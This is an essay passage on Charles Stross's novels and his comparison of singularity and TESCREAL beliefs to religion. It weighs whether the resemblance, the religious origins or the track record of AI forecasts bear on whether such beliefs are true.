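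Even a Matrioshka brain could not go through every possible human genome. Real genomes vary at millions of places, but just 300 places with two options each would give about 2×10⁹⁰ combinations, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

The narrator wonders whether the Vile Offspring adopted this "heresy", because they begin sending resimulated people to Saturn, a resurrection without a loving God. The guide lists possible motives, including historical research, role-playing games, revenge and economic forgery. It also includes separate explanations for clergy and a warning to everyone that "applied theological engineering" is highly illegal.

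### Pixie dust, a Welsh juror and the Torment Nexus

Stross's early complaints were about other novelists. In a Guardian interview quoted in *The Rapture of the Nerds* (Canavan, 2008), he said that many writers had misunderstood Vinge's idea and turned the singularity into "a substitute for magic pixie dust that could do anything".

*The Rapture of the Nerds* (2012), a comic novel Stross wrote with Cory Doctorow, takes the joke as its title. It grew out of two novellas. Stross told Locus that he sent Doctorow the first thousand words of an abandoned story, and Doctorow continued it. For years they were too busy to write the final part. Then an April Fool's article in Locus announced that they would write the authorised sequel to Ayn Rand's *Atlas Shrugged*, and this prompted them to find the time. Rand's ghost appears towards the end of the book.

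The story takes place late in the twenty-first century, when a cloud of uploaded minds surrounds the sun and about a billion people still live on Earth. The cloud sometimes sends down designs for new technology, and juries of ordinary people decide whether to allow them. Huw, a bad-tempered Welsh environmentalist who trusts nothing more complicated than his bicycle, volunteers for a jury to block one. He ends up as an upload himself, pleading for humanity's survival. The book is full of invented words, such as "meatsuit" for a body. A reader's review, Seven Circumstances' *Weird and Funny The Rapture of the Nerds by Doctorow Stross* (2017), says it took three readings to get the gist.

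The title suggests more scorn than either writer felt. In the discussion with Lebkowsky and Newcomb, Doctorow described the book's attitude as "measured ambivalence" and said parts of the singularity story excited him as much as they did its keenest promoters. Stross called himself "a skeptic, not a hater" and thought it would be "kind of cool" if everyone went to AI heaven tomorrow.

In the same discussion, Stross listed the unspoken beliefs of traditional science fiction, including faith in progress through science, a colonial attitude to unexplored territory, and the idea that humanity was the goal of evolution. He compared this last idea to the verse in Genesis that gives humans dominion over the animals.

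By 2023 Stross was worried about readers who had acted on such beliefs. That November he gave a talk in Stuttgart called "We're sorry we created the Torment Nexus". The title comes from an internet joke in which a company proudly unveils the Torment Nexus from the classic novel *Don't Create the Torment Nexus*. Werdmuller (2023), in *We're sorry we created the Torment Nexus*, quotes Stross's "heartfelt apology" for his part in the rise of Silicon Valley's oligarchs. Stross also said that rich technologists had read 1980s cyberpunk novels and "mistook a dystopia for a road map" (quoted in Willison, *5 posts tagged “charlie-stross”*).

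*Science Fiction Is Not a Manual for the Future* (2023) notes that Stross cited Karl Schroeder, who had recently made a similar case against relying on the ideas of twentieth-century science fiction. Stross thinks novelists don't deserve such trust, since they write to entertain and earn a living. Werdmuller quotes him in *Charles Stross on tech oligarchs trying to build the torment nexus* as saying that "any foresight is strictly coincidental".

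Science fiction has influenced people who build AI. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has called Iain M. Banks's Culture novels the best picture of a future with human-level AI. But the Culture is a socialist utopia, so Hassabis was not using a dystopia as a model.

*Accelerando* may have had the same kind of influence. *There and Back Again*, a scholarly article on science fiction and popular science, treats the novel as making uploading and the singularity seem normal and so encouraging people to believe in them. A commenter under Arnold's post remembered "near-messianic believers" in the 2000s, thought books like this one were partly responsible, and suspected this was why Stross had stopped writing them. Stross did not intend this, but a reader who enjoys the bulletins and misses what happens to humanity could easily think the book is promoting the singularity.

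### The TESCREAL remarks

Stross made his strongest comparison with religion in 2025, in his comments on *Accelerando as a "Slow, Reasonably Nice Takeoff" Story*. He was criticizing TESCREAL, an acronym coined by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres for a group of movements they consider closely related: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Stross wrote that self-described rationalists were trying to recreate "the Christian design patterns underlying their early socialization" while leaving out God and Jesus. In programming, a design pattern is a standard solution that programmers can rebuild in new code. He added that he was raised Jewish and wanted no part in this.

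Stross had thought this way for years. In *Dude, you broke the Future!*, a December 2017 talk to a hackers' congress, he called transhumanism a Christian heresy and argued that something that looks like a religion probably is one.

There are three claims here, and people who use the joke often run them together:

1. Belief in a singularity resembles religion.
2. It descends from religion.
3. It is therefore false.

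### How close is the resemblance?

Besides the parallels in the table, the two beliefs appeal to the same wishes. *The Rapture of the Nerds* (it.gen.nz, 2009) lists reasons to want to upload, starting with immortality and freedom from a decaying body, and explains that the phrase mocks people's breathless enthusiasm for uploading.

Ray Kurzweil is the clearest example. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he told an audience in 2024 that by 2029 medicine would give diligent people back a year of life for every year that passed, and more after that. He will turn 81 in 2029. In case he dies first, he plans to leave instructions for robots to sort through his belongings after the singularity. The editor Kevin Kelly remarked that people who predict a utopia always expect it to arrive before they die.

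In The Guardian's *God in the Machine*, Meghan O'Gieblyn describes moving from one belief to the other. She grew up in a Christian sect whose pastors kept announcing new dates for the Rapture. After losing her faith, she discovered a book by Kurzweil, carried it everywhere in her backpack, and worried that someone might see her with it. She found his prophecies more convincing than the pastors' because Moore's law seemed to support them.

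Believers can also protect their belief from criticism. In his 1996 message, Yudkowsky told sceptics that every argument they could raise "is derived from your merely human mind". That reply would rule out any objection, although he allowed that he might be wrong too.

The comparison has limits. The Rapture saves people for their faith, but Kurzweil told everyone in the room that, whether or not they believed him, they could live for centuries if they survived the next five years. He expects medicine and computers to make this possible, without a miracle or a judgement.

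Wishful thinking also doesn't explain why many people expect superintelligence and dread it. In 1996 Yudkowsky wrote that superhuman minds would "of course" be ethical and that people should create them as soon as possible. In 2025 he and Nate Soares published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Arnold is pessimistic too.

Some critics include this fear in the comparison. Boucher reproduces the synopsis of a 2016 talk in which the programmer Maciej Cegłowski called apocalyptic ideas a hazard that "preferentially infects smart people" and distracts them from practical work. He meant warnings about superintelligence as well as hopes for it. The fear does resemble religion in form, since the Book of Revelation is also frightening. But someone who thinks that AI will probably kill their children does not believe it because it is comforting. Critics would need to propose another motive,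 such as the wish to live at the most important moment in history, and it is harder to show that this wish persuades people.

### Where the ideas came from

Parts of TESCREAL do have religious origins. Futurismic's *Singularity linkage* reported on a Stross blog post, "Federov's Rapture", about the nineteenth-century Russian thinker Nikolai Fedorov. Fedorov was a devout Orthodox Christian who wanted science to resurrect everyone who had ever died, and to settle other planets to make room for them. The C in TESCREAL refers to his followers, the cosmists. Tipler took the name of his theory, the Omega Point, from a Jesuit priest, Pierre Teilhard de Chardin.

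The idea of an intelligence explosion has a different origin, in arguments that don't depend on a soul, a saviour or a resurrection. I. J. Good's argument was about machines that design better machines, and Vinge's was about the progress of hardware.

Stross's point about early socialisation is weaker still. Yudkowsky grew up in an Orthodox Jewish family, and Kurzweil's parents were secular Jews who raised him as a Unitarian. Stross could answer that everyone in the West absorbs Christian stories, but Judaism also has a messiah and a resurrection of the dead, so these ideas need not have come from Christianity.

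Hughes gives a more plausible account in *The Politics of Transhumanism and the Techno-Millennial Imagination, 1626–2030*. He describes transhumanism as a modern form of very old wishes, found in many cultures, to transform the body and society. Before the Enlightenment, people could express these wishes only through religion, magical medicine and spiritual practices. On this view, transhumanism resembles religion mainly because people have never wanted to die, and anyone who imagines a technology that could prevent death will imagine something like heaven.

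### Does it follow that they are wrong?

An idea can resemble a religious belief, and even come from a religious person, and still be true. Georges Lemaître, who proposed in 1931 that the universe began as a single "primeval atom", was a Catholic priest. The astronomer Fred Hoyle, who named the theory the "big bang", disliked it partly because it sounded like Genesis. Radio astronomers settled the matter in the 1960s by detecting radiation left over from the early universe.

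The origin of a belief matters when we rely on the believer's judgement. Kurzweil badly wants ageing to end in 2029, which is a good reason to discount his confidence, but not his figures on computing power, since anyone can check those.

Many of the forecasts can be checked as well. Vinge knew the complaint that believers always put the event comfortably far in the future. In *Technological Singularity*, a version of his 1993 essay, he mentions Charles Platt's observation that AI enthusiasts had been promising such things for thirty years, and says this is why he gives a definite window, 2005 to 2030. *A double feature on the Extropians* looks back at forecasts that Eric Drexler, Nick Szabo and five other Extropians made in 1995. Kurzweil's promise for 2029 is easy to test too. Since about 1840, life expectancy in the longest-lived countries has risen by roughly three months a year, so progress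 would have to become about four times as fast to add a full year every year.

Religions can also make checkable predictions, so a better test for telling forecasting from religion is what people do when a prediction fails. The American preacher William Miller predicted that Christ would return by October 1844, and everyone could see that this didn't happen. Some of his followers then decided that the date was right but that the event had taken place in heaven.

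By that test, the record of those who expect a singularity is mixed. In 2010 Kurzweil rated 86 percent of his predictions for 2009 as correct or essentially correct, but volunteers recruited by the researcher Stuart Armstrong judged fewer than half true. In 2012 Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years ahead, which supports Platt's complaint. But the two found no sign that forecasters tended to choose dates just before their own deaths, so Kelly's remark fits Kurzweil better than it fits the field.

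This means that sceptics have to argue against the forecasts themselves, not that a singularity will come. Stross argued against them in 2011 when he wrote about what engineers would want to build.

### Arnold's question

In the discussion under his post, Arnold told Stross that he could see where the comparison with Christianity came from. He asked what it would look like to model the future and prepare for it sensibly in a way that "didn't feel that way". He also asked what Stross expected to happen now that AI was becoming prominent in real life.

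Stross replied that he was something of a sceptic and that current AI was a bubble. This answered the second question but not the first. If nothing like superintelligence is coming, nobody needs to prepare for it, but a person who is unsure still has to decide what to do.

People prepare for unlikely disasters all the time without seeming religious. The Dutch, for example, have built sea defences to withstand a storm expected once in 10,000 years. They estimate the risk, revise the estimate when new data arrive, and compare the cost of a higher dyke with the damage it would prevent. Someone worried about AI could do much the same by saying in advance what evidence would change their mind and favouring precautions that would be useful even if their fears turned out to be wrong. But there is no record of superintelligences to match the long Dutch records of storms, so estimates of the risk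 from AI depend much more on argument.

The rest of Stross's answer was about a space opera novel he has been writing, with interruptions, since 2015. It is set in the far future, in a universe that has faster-than-light travel but no singularity, uploading or simulated afterlife, and where minds like ours cannot build a superhuman AI. TESCREAL survives there as a pattern for successful evangelical religions, which spring up among technological civilisations and fight holy wars. Stross has designed this universe so that the believers are wrong, unlike MacLeod's nerds, who were right. In 2025 Stross hoped to see the novel published within two or three years.
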